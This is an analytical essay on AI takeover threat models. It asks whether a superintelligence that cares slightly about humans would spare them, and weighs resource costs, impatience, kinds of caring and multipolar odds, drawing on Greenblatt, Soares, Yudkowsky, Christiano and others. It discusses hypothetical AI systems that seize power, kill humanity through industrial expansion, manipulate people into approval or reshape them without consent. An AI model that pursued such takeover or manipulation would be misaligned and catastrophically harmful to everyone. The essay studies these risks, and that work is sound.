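# Would one superintelligence that cares about humans be enough to protect humanity?

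## The question, and what sparing humanity would cost

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are openly trying, and much of the writing on AI risk concerns what would happen if one had goals its makers never intended. The outcome that worries people most is takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their consent. Many writers expect that everyone would die soon afterwards. Others doubt this because keeping people alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so even a very slight concern for humans, perhaps in only one such system, might be enough to save them.

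The hope is that sparing humanity would take few resources and that some superintelligence would be willing to give them up. In this report, a superintelligence is caring if it would give up at least some resources for the sake of living humans, and indifferent if it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. Most of the dispute is about whether a caring superintelligence would exist and what its caring would involve. The resources needed are easier to estimate, though the estimate depends a good deal on when they are measured and what they are compared with.

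In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt excludes two cases from his definition of takeover. (Redwood is a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.) In the first, AI systems get power from humans through deals that they largely honour. In the second, digital minds descended from humans, such as running copies of people's brains, hold an appreciable part of the power. That leaves the case where humans have nothing to bargain with and no say.

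### Why indifference would be enough to kill

Greenblatt thinks that an AI takeover would more likely than not leave some humans alive. Yet he agrees with the pessimists that all humans would die if the AI systems in charge had no reason at all to keep them alive. The most likely cause is industrial expansion, the rapid growth of machines, factories and energy capture on Earth and then in space.

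Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and that living things contain both. He recalls, while warning that he has not redone the calculation in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. The gain is small, but it comes early, when a little extra speed compounds. A faster start lets probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

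Soares argues that even with the whole solar system at its disposal, a superintelligence would harvest forests and people, because the biosphere would yield more energy than collecting it would take. It would then harvest the Sun as well, which would be lethal by itself. A Dyson sphere, meaning a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output, would leave Earth dark and frozen even if nothing harmed humans directly. The solar system holds enough material for one, though one sceptical reader doubted this. Mercury, Venus and Mars, spread out at Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a shell about four millimetres thick.

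Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares about a great deal, commented under Soares's essay that the Dyson sphere is the less important danger. He expects rapid industrialisation to wreck the climate first. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, which would have to double about fourteen times to match the sunlight. Nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat, and a planet sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. So if factories on the ground, running on fusion or on power beamed from space, released as much heat as the Sun supplies, the temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. That would raise the average from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C, before any feedback from water vapour.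 An industry that doubled every month would reach that level in a little over a year, even if nobody had decided to kill anyone.

Soares adds a separate motive. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and disassembling them could be easier than watching them forever. This part of the case looks weak for a system already in full control. Carl Shulman, in the same discussion, observed that several superintelligent guards for every human would not cost much beside what the human eats. Another reader suggested that the system could simply smash human technology, since eight billion people without computers would not produce a rival any time soon. (Most of them might starve without supply chains, so this is not much of a mercy.)

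All of this assumes that the system keeps wanting more energy instead of settling for a few gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, defends that assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). His short answer is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His longer answer is that a system with a hundred loosely related wants probably has at least one that more energy would always help satisfy a little better. He compares such a system to the chess engine Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn even when it is winning easily, and says that no equally simple engine would play as well while letting pawns go.

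That comparison is weaker than he suggests. A reader pointed out that game-playing programs trained only to maximise their chance of winning do ease off once a win is secure. The Go program KataGo would pass when it judged that passing and moving won equally often, and researchers built an opponent that beat it by exploiting this habit. Skilled systems are therefore not automatically relentless. But this is less reassuring if there are several AI systems. Greenblatt points out that if even some of them want a fast expansion, it happens and Earth changes, unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

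### Three situations, and what "protect" can mean

In the simplest case, a single superintelligence holds effectively all power and cares slightly about humans. It alone sets the pace of the industrial expansion, and it bears the whole loss from slowing down.

A caring superintelligence would have a harder time protecting humanity if it were one of several on Earth. If it controlled a tenth of the factories, the other nine tenths would be enough to ruin the planet. Its own restraint would then protect nobody, and it would have to persuade, compensate or restrain the other systems. Soares and Christiano are partly talking about different situations. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive advantage quickly and does not foresee long fights over resources, while Christiano thinks conflict among powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

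The caring superintelligence may instead be far away, in another galaxy or in a part of reality that no signal from Earth can ever reach. In that case, the systems that run Earth are indifferent to humans, and the distant one cannot protect anyone from them. It might still give them a reason to spare humans, either by rewarding those systems when the two civilisations eventually meet or through acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other does.

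In each situation, "survival" is also ambiguous, since people mean very different things by it. One version that takes very few resources keeps people as uploads, which are running digital copies of their brains, and clears away their bodies along with everything else. Whether that counts as survival depends partly on the person. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not be content with it on reflection. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a superintelligence that preserves even less, keeping only genetic data and the archives of the internet and restarting humanity from them when convenient. Humanity would have a future in that case, but everyone now alive would be dead.

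A shelter would keep people physically alive in sealed habitats while the oceans boil outside. Leaving the Earth intact would also preserve the seas, the forests and the sunlight, and is probably what most people picture when they hear that a superintelligence might leave humans alone.

Self-government would take hardly any energy, but it would require the superintelligence to refrain from arranging human affairs as it sees fit. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that even if superintelligences respected human property, people would be pets at best, free in their private lives but irrelevant to where civilisation goes. Humans could also lack a meaningful share of the cosmos. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live as well as a tiny allotment of matter permits, and the only thing wrong is the allotment's size. Individuals could never grow to match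 the strongest superintelligences, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. In the very distant future, the allotment would also run out.

The argument that sparing humanity would take few resources applies only to the lower rungs of this ladder: uploads, shelters, an intact Earth and, with a bit more goodwill, human self-government on that Earth. It doesn't apply to a share of the cosmos, because giving humans even one per cent would mean giving up one per cent of all resources.

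### The price

The best-known figure concerns sunlight. Earth presents a disc of area πr² to the Sun, where r is the planet's radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time the Sun's light has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance, about 150 billion metres. The share that falls on Earth is therefore

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{3.0\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx 4.55\times10^{-10},$$

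a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky, who gives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, turned the number into money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune comes to $77.18. A superintelligence that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up what Arnault gives up when he parts with $77. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault does not in fact send $77 to whoever asks, but the number itself is common ground.

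Greenblatt measures the loss against all the resources that AI systems from Earth will ever get hold of, which far exceed those of one star. On that scale the lost sunlight is negligible. Ord puts the total starlight of the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach, at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and Earth's sunlight is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that. The larger loss comes from delay. If the machines must keep Earth habitable, or must build shelters before they do anything drastic, their industrial expansion starts more slowly, and every delay puts some galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt guesses that keeping physical humans alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, losing well under a billionth of eventual resources. He thinks preserving Earth would use more than that, but probably still less than a billionth,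 and keeping humans only as uploads would use something like a trillionth. Christiano gave a similar range in his reply to Soares, putting the gain from killing everyone at between one part in a billion and one in a trillion, and the delay at "more like a month than a year".

Greenblatt does not show how he gets from a month to a fraction, but Ord's cosmology allows a check. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, there is a distance beyond which nothing sent from Earth now can ever arrive. It stands at 16.5 billion light years, and it shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume goes as the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is roughly

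$$\frac{3}{16.5\times10^{9}}\approx 1.8\times10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 5 billion, as Ord says. In absolute terms that is three whole galaxies a year, out of some 20 billion. The proportion hardly changes if the spacecraft are slow, so long as they manage more than about 2 per cent of the speed of light.

A year's delay thus loses about a fifth of a billionth, and a month's delay about one part in 65 billion. Greenblatt's ceiling of a billionth holds, since reaching it would take more than five years of delay. His figure of a trillionth for uploads corresponds to a delay of about two days, which is not absurd if a superintelligence can scan everyone quickly, though nobody knows whether it can.

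These numbers assume that no one else will claim the reachable universe. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?* that expanding alien civilisations will fill all of space within about a billion years (give or take a factor of ten), so Earth's descendants can claim much less than Ord's sphere. Each year of delay would then lose a larger share of what they could claim. If the frontier with the aliens lies about a billion light years out, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million, and a month's delay about one part in 4 billion. If it lies ten times closer, a month's delay loses about one part in 400 million, which exceeds Greenblatt's ceiling but is still too little to fight over, so the premise holds.

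### When a month is expensive

The argument is weaker for the period soon after a takeover. These fractions are tiny because they are measured against what AI systems could own in the far future, such as galaxies. On the day after a takeover, the AI systems would own only what humans used to own. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. Comparing that figure, and Earth's sunlight, with the levels of power in Ord's paper shows how quickly the share falls.

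| What the AI systems command | Total power (watts) | Share needed to run 8 billion human bodies | Share needed to leave Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human industry as it is now | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 in 15 | more than the total |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 4 in a million | all of it |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 5 in 10¹⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 in 10²⁶ | 5 in 10²¹ |
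| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 in 10³⁵ | 5 in 10³⁰ |

At the start, human metabolism alone takes about 7 per cent of the total energy supply. Feeding people takes more, because growing and delivering food uses much more energy than the food contains. Keeping Earth intact requires an even larger sacrifice. Until the factories move into space, they have to run on Earth, and keeping the planet cool enough for people limits how much they can do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a superintelligence that would pay a dollar for your survival. A dollar would not be enough in an economy that is taking the planet apart, because breathable air and a place to stand would be expensive manufactured goods.

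Setting aside power for humans early on would matter little to a patient sole superintelligence that cares slightly about them. Suppose its industry grows exponentially and it reserves a fixed amount of power for humans, equal to a fraction f of what it has at the beginning. In the simplest growth model, where it reinvests the rest, the long-run effect is the same as starting with 1 − f of the original capital, which sets growth back by log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings. If f is one fifteenth, the delay is a tenth of a doubling, or three days if the economy doubles monthly. If food and housing take ten times the power of bare metabolism, the delay grows to about one and a half doublings, or some seven weeks. Even a large early share therefore causes only a short delay, which is a negligible loss by Ord's arithmetic. This sketch leaves out the heat limit, which could well be the larger loss. Faster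 growth shortens the delay from a given sacrifice, which may be why Christiano thinks that believers in an extremely fast takeoff should put the delay at hours or days.

Delay would matter far more to an impatient superintelligence, one that values things less the later they come, as a person does who prefers $100 today to $105 next year. If it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 per cent of everything it wants, nearly 300 million times the physical loss that follows from Ord's figures. Its slight concern for humans would then have to outweigh that loss. To keep the loss below one part in a million, its discount rate would have to be below about 0.001 per cent a year. Human institutions have far higher rates, and it isn't obvious why AI systems trained by human companies on tasks with deadlines would be so much more patient.

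Greenblatt lists impatience among the cases where a tiny motive to spare humans fails, and he adds that the system itself might not see the preferences behind it as impatience. He partly answers this worry by arguing that impatient systems have less to gain from a takeover, particularly if it takes long enough for much of the value to be lost, and would be readier to accept deals from humans instead. That seems like a good reason to expect fewer takeovers by such systems. It helps little once a takeover has happened, because by then the impatient system has its factories and wants to use them immediately.

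Impatience also pushes the superintelligence towards weaker forms of protection. If it still cares slightly about humans, it has every reason to prefer the form of survival that gets people out of the way fastest. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one contributor suggests that the superintelligence may lose least by digitising everyone at once, so that it can begin its expansion on Earth immediately, and running the uploads or rebuilding the bodies later. Another worries that it may want to turn the biosphere into computing hardware before it has worked out how to upload anyone, in which case a discount rate above zero could be enough to make it go ahead.

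When the caring superintelligence is one of several on Earth, it may have to act impatiently even if it isn't impatient by nature. As Christiano explains, a few days' head start brings AI society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but it can bring one competitor a much larger share of the total. If two systems of equal size each double monthly, and one waits a month for the sake of humans, it ends up with a third of their combined resources instead of half. The universe loses one part in 65 billion, while the caring superintelligence loses a third of its share. Using the smaller figure for this situation assumes that the systems have agreed not to race.

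So the premise holds for a sole superintelligence that is patient, and for several that coordinate. Even then, the small amount of resources needed to spare humanity is weaker evidence that it would be spared than people sometimes suppose. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, but that whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it and very little on his $170 billion. He also couldn't buy everything that costs $77, because he would run out of money before the three-billionth item, and there are many more possible items than that.

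Christiano, on the optimistic side, accepts the conditional but finds it hard to believe that no one would want to spare humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. But he also notes that if killing everyone gains a superintelligence only a billionth of its resources, a faint wish to be rid of humans would decide the matter as easily as a faint wish to keep them.

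## What kind of concern would keep humans safe

After a takeover by a sole superintelligence, people would have nothing to bargain with and no rival power to appeal to, so their survival would depend on its concern for them. Sparing them would probably lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. But even if more than a billionth of its concern were for people, they would not necessarily survive, because that concern could take several forms, and under some of them everyone dies.

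### A price, a taste or a tie-breaker

The superintelligence might accept a loss up to a certain limit to keep the people now living from dying. If sparing them means a smaller loss than that, they live. Concern of this form protects people better the stronger it is, since a superintelligence that cares twice as much will accept twice the loss.

A superintelligence might instead have a taste for humanity, meaning that it values human-like beings and wants more of them, or better ones. This taste gives no special place to the eight billion people who already exist. Our bodies need oceans, crops and breathable air, which makes them a wasteful way to produce human-like beings. By its own standards, the superintelligence would do better to get rid of us and make beings that need fewer resources or that it considers improved. A stronger taste would only give it more reason to replace us.

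Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry to illustrate the problem in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that loved symmetry might not keep humans, even though they are symmetrical and make a lot of car wheels. It could rearrange a human's atoms into something more symmetrical, or turn civilisation into factories that produce symmetrical objects faster. An interest in humans as historical relics has much the same problem. They write in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence could satisfy this interest with brains preserved in amber or a file recording how everyone's atoms used to be arranged.

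The weakest form of concern would only break ties. One reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover expects most AIs to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the training data. The same reader doesn't find this reassuring, since no superintelligence would ever face that choice. It would have several galaxies of computing hardware either way, and would choose between leaving one more solar system to humans and turning that into hardware too. A preference that only breaks ties would be too weak to make it give up the extra hardware. By this reader's rough estimate, a person living in minimal comfort uses about eight tonnes of matter, which at the physical limits of computation could do in one second what all of today's computers would do in about three billion years.

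### Eight billion lives against the stars

Another reader, commenting on the notes at Redwood Research, put a price on lives in numbers. For the superintelligence in this example, killing a living human counts as −1, giving a star to humans counts as +10, and using a star itself counts as +1,000. The lives of all eight billion people then weigh as much as

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}}{1000}=8\times10^{6}$$

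stars, or 8 million. The reader infers that this superintelligence would slow its industrial expansion to avoid killing anyone, since people are worth far more to it than the solar system and far less than everything it could reach. It would never give them a second star, because a star in its own hands is worth a hundred times as much to it. Humans would live, plausibly happily, on a fixed allowance.

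Counting the stars lost to delay makes the result worse. The Milky Way alone has about 100 billion stars, which this superintelligence values 12,500 times as highly as everyone alive. On Ord's figures, the reachable universe shines as brightly as about 10²⁰ Suns, and a month's delay loses one part in 65 billion of it, or roughly 1.5 billion Suns. At 1,000 points per star, that is a loss of 1.5 trillion points, against the 8 billion the superintelligence would lose if everyone died. It would leave humans the Sun, but it wouldn't wait a month while its machines built shelters. It would accept a delay of just under four hours at most. For it to wait a month, each death would have to count as about −190 points, or roughly a fifth of a star instead of a thousandth.

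Whether this superintelligence kills everyone would depend on how far away the nearest aliens are, and people would be safer if the aliens were closer. Suppose that aliens confine Earth's machines to a region a billion light years in radius, as Hanson's theory allows. That region holds about 1/4,500 as many stars as Ord's, and a month's delay loses nearly 6 million of them. A willingness to give up 8 million stars to spare humanity would then be just enough. The delay loses a larger share of the stars than it would in Ord's region, but it loses fewer stars, and this superintelligence decides by the number lost.

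### Whether a slight concern gets a slight share

The argument that protecting humans would take few resources usually relies on a different kind of concern, in which a superintelligence that gives humans a billionth of the weight in its decisions also sets aside a billionth of its resources for them. A third reader of Greenblatt's notes called this inference from weight to resources a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will buy peaches every time, rather than an apple one time in a hundred, unless they tire of peaches.

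A small calculation shows how much depends on tiring of peaches. Let s be the weight on humans, R the superintelligence's total resources and y the amount it gives to humans. If doubling its resources always makes them worth twice as much to it, it chooses y to maximise

$$(1-s)(R-y)+s\,y ,$$

and for any s below one half the best choice is y = 0. If instead every doubling of its resources adds the same amount of value as the last, it maximises

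$$(1-s)\ln(R-y)+s\ln y ,$$

and the best choice is y = sR. A weight of one billionth gets humans nothing in the former case and exactly a billionth of everything in the latter. A mind that worked like a parliament, with many factions that each controlled a budget, would also hand out shares. The objector agrees that humans often behave this way, but sees no general reason to expect it from systems that developers train by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

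The same reader considers a model that chooses somewhat randomly, favouring the options it cares about more, and that would preserve Earth one time in ten if asked once. If preserving Earth is a long project that takes ten independent decisions with the same odds, the chance that the model chooses to preserve it every time is one in ten billion. A competent planner would presumably decide once and stick to it, so a superintelligence probably wouldn't fail this way. But the example is a decent reason not to read too much into what a present-day model picks when asked a quick question.

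Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he means being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions one actually faces, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call the peaches case a slight preference, and he agrees that the size of the cosmos could outweigh a slight preference. He also concedes that a superintelligence that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who merely happened to be using some of that matter first. But people often aren't like that, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

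That answer is partly a matter of definition, but the galaxy example gives it some support. A person who refuses that trade is refusing to do something to people who already exist, not judging that eight billion lives are worth more than 100 billion stars. Their refusal doesn't weaken when astronomers find more galaxies. So the low-cost argument works only if the superintelligence either sets aside a share of its resources for humans or refuses such trades in the same way. Many systems that would truthfully report caring about humans a little would do neither.

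### The argument between Christiano and Soares

Even a superintelligence that reliably set aside a billionth of its resources would have to decide how to use them. Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023 in the comments under one of Soares's essays, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints the exchange.

Christiano described a concern for the lives and wishes of other creatures, rather than a mere taste for cows or people, and used cows as his example. Humans like the look of cows, which well-designed cow-shaped objects could satisfy better, but he wrote that they also care a little about actual cows getting what they want. They try not to do things to cows that the cows would find perverse if they understood. People kill cows when it helps them with something else, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity as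 a whole would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. He asks much less of an AI, just enough concern to make a trivial effort.

Christiano used the word "kindness", which he didn't much like, for a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares thought the word had too many other associations and called this pseudokindness instead. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on this in precisely the right way, people now living would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it in precisely the right way.

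An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, for example, but then only the most careful people would survive unharmed. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they knew more and were wiser, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. Soares thinks that most people don't yet realise they could ask for the last of these, and that the alternatives could leave them "unrecognizable and broken". A superintelligence would be able to work out which reading humans would endorse on reflection, but it might not be aiming for that one.

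Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish rise to a higher state and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Nobody spends even a small sum on one thing when the same money could buy something they like better. The replacement problem applies here too, with improved fish in place of improved humans.

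Christiano answered that ordinary people, except for some utilitarians, don't help in this way. When the creatures they are trying to help really dislike what is on offer, they try something else. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that could talk, had preferences about as coherent as ours, and was waiting for humans to arrive. One member says that the humans gain nothing from murder and seem to care slightly, so maybe they will let the species get on with its life. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano thought this certainty was unreasonable. Respecting someone's preferences normally involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and he didn't think anyone had to extrapolate a volition to avoid killing everybody.

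Soares said he was instead picturing creatures with inconsistent preferences, who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He noted that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Someone who gives people power before they have the wisdom to use it can ruin them, even while doing only what they ask.

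One reader had a good reply to this, which was that the superintelligence could just leave the aliens alone. If it is afraid of ruining them, it can decline to give them any power. Nearly all of Soares's examples involve a superintelligence that gives generously, but the hope discussed here requires only one that will accept a small loss to avoid doing harm.

The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them. He thought concern about existing agents might be a common result of messy drives, and that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He also mentioned AIs that confine people and then, within those confines, give them power before they have the wisdom to use it. The concession is small in probability, but it makes the survivors' condition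 matter as well as their survival, and some of them would count as dead under Greenblatt's definitions. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI, without someone's informed consent, changes them in a way they would find as bad as dying or turns them into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

### Concern gone wrong

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), also from their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would change a small preference for human welfare, so the AI wouldn't simply set aside a billionth of its resources to satisfy it. Many people want to preserve nature, but a humanity with enough power would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and would at least provide anaesthetic for animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve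 humans would probably want to change them too.

Even without such distortion, an AI could interpret a wish for "free people getting what they want" in many ways. The table lists their examples, along with the case of edited humans. The last column applies Christiano's test of the ordinary helper, who asks first and stops when people refuse.

| What the superintelligence does | What happens | Would asking first, and stopping at a refusal, prevent it? |
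|---|---|---|
| Edits people to suit its other preferences | Something lives on, but perhaps not us | Yes, if it asks before the edit |
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | Humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that | Yes, because almost everyone else would object |
| Separates people and grants each one limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | Not the ruin, since each of them asked for it |
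| Builds a small world that satisfies every apparent preference, including spite | The world fills with cruelty | Mostly, if the victims can refuse |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | The rules chafe for tens of thousands of years | Yes, if it keeps asking |
| Lets humanity change, with its thumb on the scales | People grow into something twisted to its preferences | No, because the people it has shaped will agree |
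| Counts nearly all life forms equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes | Only if it gives human refusals priority |
| Uploads everyone into a simulation and leaves them to it | Whoever first masters the simulation rules it until the stars die | Yes, if people can refuse the upload |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this list as a set of predictions. They expect that no AI would start down this path, and that if one did, the outcome would be stranger. The list shows that caring can go wrong in many ways, but it is less convincing as evidence that nearly every way of caring goes wrong. If the AI accepted people's refusals, that alone would prevent most of the outcomes listed.

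Manipulation is the hardest problem to deal with. A superintelligence that can persuade anyone of anything can always get people to agree, and they might never notice that they had once wanted something else. It could also create new beings that approve of what it does, without having to persuade anyone. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, an AI called Consensus-1 has no rival. It kills everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones, and its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 there are bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit all day in office-like rooms, looking at readouts of events and excitedly approving of everything, which satisfies some drives that Consensus-1 inherited from an earlier system.

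This story isn't evidence about what AI systems will want, but it clearly illustrates a taste for humanity, in which the superintelligence values humans for their approval. It isn't hard to imagine how such a taste could arise, since companies train their systems partly on whether people like the answers. A superintelligence with this taste would get approval more reliably from creatures that can't refuse it than from people who can.

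### A narrow target or a simple one

Yudkowsky and Soares call the right sort of caring a small, narrow target, and say that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic. Christiano thinks this badly misrepresents how values work. Nobody can count the possible ways of caring and see what fraction are safe, so it is more useful to ask how much would have to be right about a superintelligence's concern to keep humans safe.

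Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, suggests that as a first approximation a superintelligence would need to get very little right. It would draw a boundary around humans and their surroundings, supply some resources, and not interfere with what happens inside. More refined versions would work out which outside influences can cross the boundary without corrupting the people inside. He thinks that framing the problem in terms of preferences is misleading, because it implies that the superintelligence should intervene to make every possible improvement, when its job is to offer acceptable options and avoid manipulation.

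Skill would not be the obstacle either. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity would know not to solve every problem people might enjoy working on themselves. Even Yudkowsky and Soares grant, in a footnote, that nobody would have to list every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever humans are trying to do. They think humanity might one day manage to build such an AI, though not with today's training methods.

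Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, doubts that a superintelligence would keep respecting the preferences of existing weak agents. To do so, it would need the concepts "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference", and he expects all of them to look confused to a mind that understands the world much better. He compares them to the gods that earlier people believed lived in the sky. Modern people who make no sacrifices to those gods don't feel that they have abandoned a value, because they no longer think in those terms. A superintelligence might likewise come to feel that real kindness gives no special consideration to whoever was alive when it took over, or it might direct its kindness at an idealised human that we would barely recognise.

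Greenblatt read this as a prediction that humans themselves, after enough thought, would let everyone die to free up resources, and he found that implausible. He said that on reflection he might choose to stop existing so that the resources could go to something better, but that this was partly because his present self would accept that choice. He would probably keep alive anyone who didn't want to die. He seems right about humans, but his reply is less reassuring about AI systems, whose idea of a person might have come from text and rewards, with nothing to keep it tied to the people it originally referred to.

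Human respect for autonomy also has limits. Another commenter imagines a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality requires them to build a superintelligence that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. The creatures would strongly object to any interference, but the commenter predicts that many humans would demand a violent intervention anyway, which seems likely. So even humans, who serve as the example of respect for weaker agents, would override those agents' autonomy if their plans were horrifying enough. A superintelligence could make exceptions too, and some ordinary human practice might fall under one.

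Another contributor argued that people care for each other as well as they do because, over thousands of years, those who were cared for badly could push back and force improvements. Humans under a sole superintelligence couldn't force it to do anything, and their refusals would matter only if it already had reason to honour them.

Strict non-intervention isn't quite enough either. A superintelligence that never touched anyone could still run its factories until the planet reached 70 °C. Its concern would have to extend to the surroundings that keep people alive and apply to humans in particular, since nematodes could outweigh us if every animal counted equally. It would also have to rule out manipulating people into agreement. And the superintelligence would need some way to stop people from building a rival without running the rest of their affairs. Missing any of these requirements could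 be fatal, but they are few compared with everything a good human future requires.

The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future, while Christiano asks only that the superintelligence avoid doing anything to us that we would consider as bad as murder. Respect for autonomy looks like a fairly simple target for keeping people alive and in charge of their own affairs on Earth, but training won't necessarily produce it just because it is simple to describe. This respect must also limit everything else the superintelligence wants. If it were just one value weighed against others, the superintelligence could give it up in exchange for stars, and in the worked example that would take less than four hours.

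## Whether at least one superintelligence would care

Training might only occasionally produce an AI with the right kind of concern for humans. That would be very bad if humanity had one attempt and the resulting AI became the only superintelligence. It would matter less if several superintelligences ended up sharing Earth and one that cared was enough to protect humanity.

### More systems, better odds

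In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values. If a large population survives instead, roughly a tenth of it will share them, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in that world.

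Suppose each superintelligence has an independent one in ten chance of caring about humans. Humanity's allies would then hold a tenth of the power on average, whether there is one superintelligence or many. If there is only one, they have a one in ten chance of holding all the power and otherwise hold none. In a large population, they almost always hold about a tenth. A large population could therefore greatly improve humanity's chance of survival, since sparing humanity takes so small a share of the resources, but it is no better for someone who wants as much of the cosmos as possible.

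The hope that one caring superintelligence among several on Earth would be enough asks for even less than a tenth of the population. Suppose each of n systems has a chance p of caring in a way that would keep people safe, and that the systems turn out independently of one another. The chance that none of them cares is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

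If p is 10 per cent, the chance that at least one system cares is 65 per cent with ten systems and 88 per cent with twenty. Caring slightly about humans is also a lower standard than sharing their values, so p could be higher than the figure in the thought experiment.

The formula gives the chance that a caring superintelligence exists, not the chance that it protects anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that people could die as bystanders in a long war between superintelligences, even if many of them were on humanity's side. They still tentatively prefer many systems to one, but say the opposite view could be right if persistent conflict is likely enough.

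### Systems that succeed or fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. If every developer used the same training method, and it either worked for all of them or for none, the chance of a caring superintelligence would stay at 10 per cent however many systems they built.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared method can produce caring at all. If it can, each system has a 20 per cent chance of caring, and if it can't, none of them will. Any given system still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten cares is now

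$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)\approx 45\% .$$

With twenty systems, the chance that at least one cares rises only to 49 per cent. Adding more can never raise it above 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the method cannot produce a system that cares.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think more AIs would help much. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page from their book's online supplement, they grant that people who knew how to make one AI in ten good might build a great many and hope that the good ones strike a deal on humanity's behalf. But they think a good AI is a narrow target that nobody is close to hitting even one time in ten, and that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals are no better than one.

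The table shows what this reply needs in order to work.

| Chance that any one system cares | At least one of 10, if independent | At least one of 1,000, if independent | Any number, if all share one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost certain | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | almost certain | 10% |
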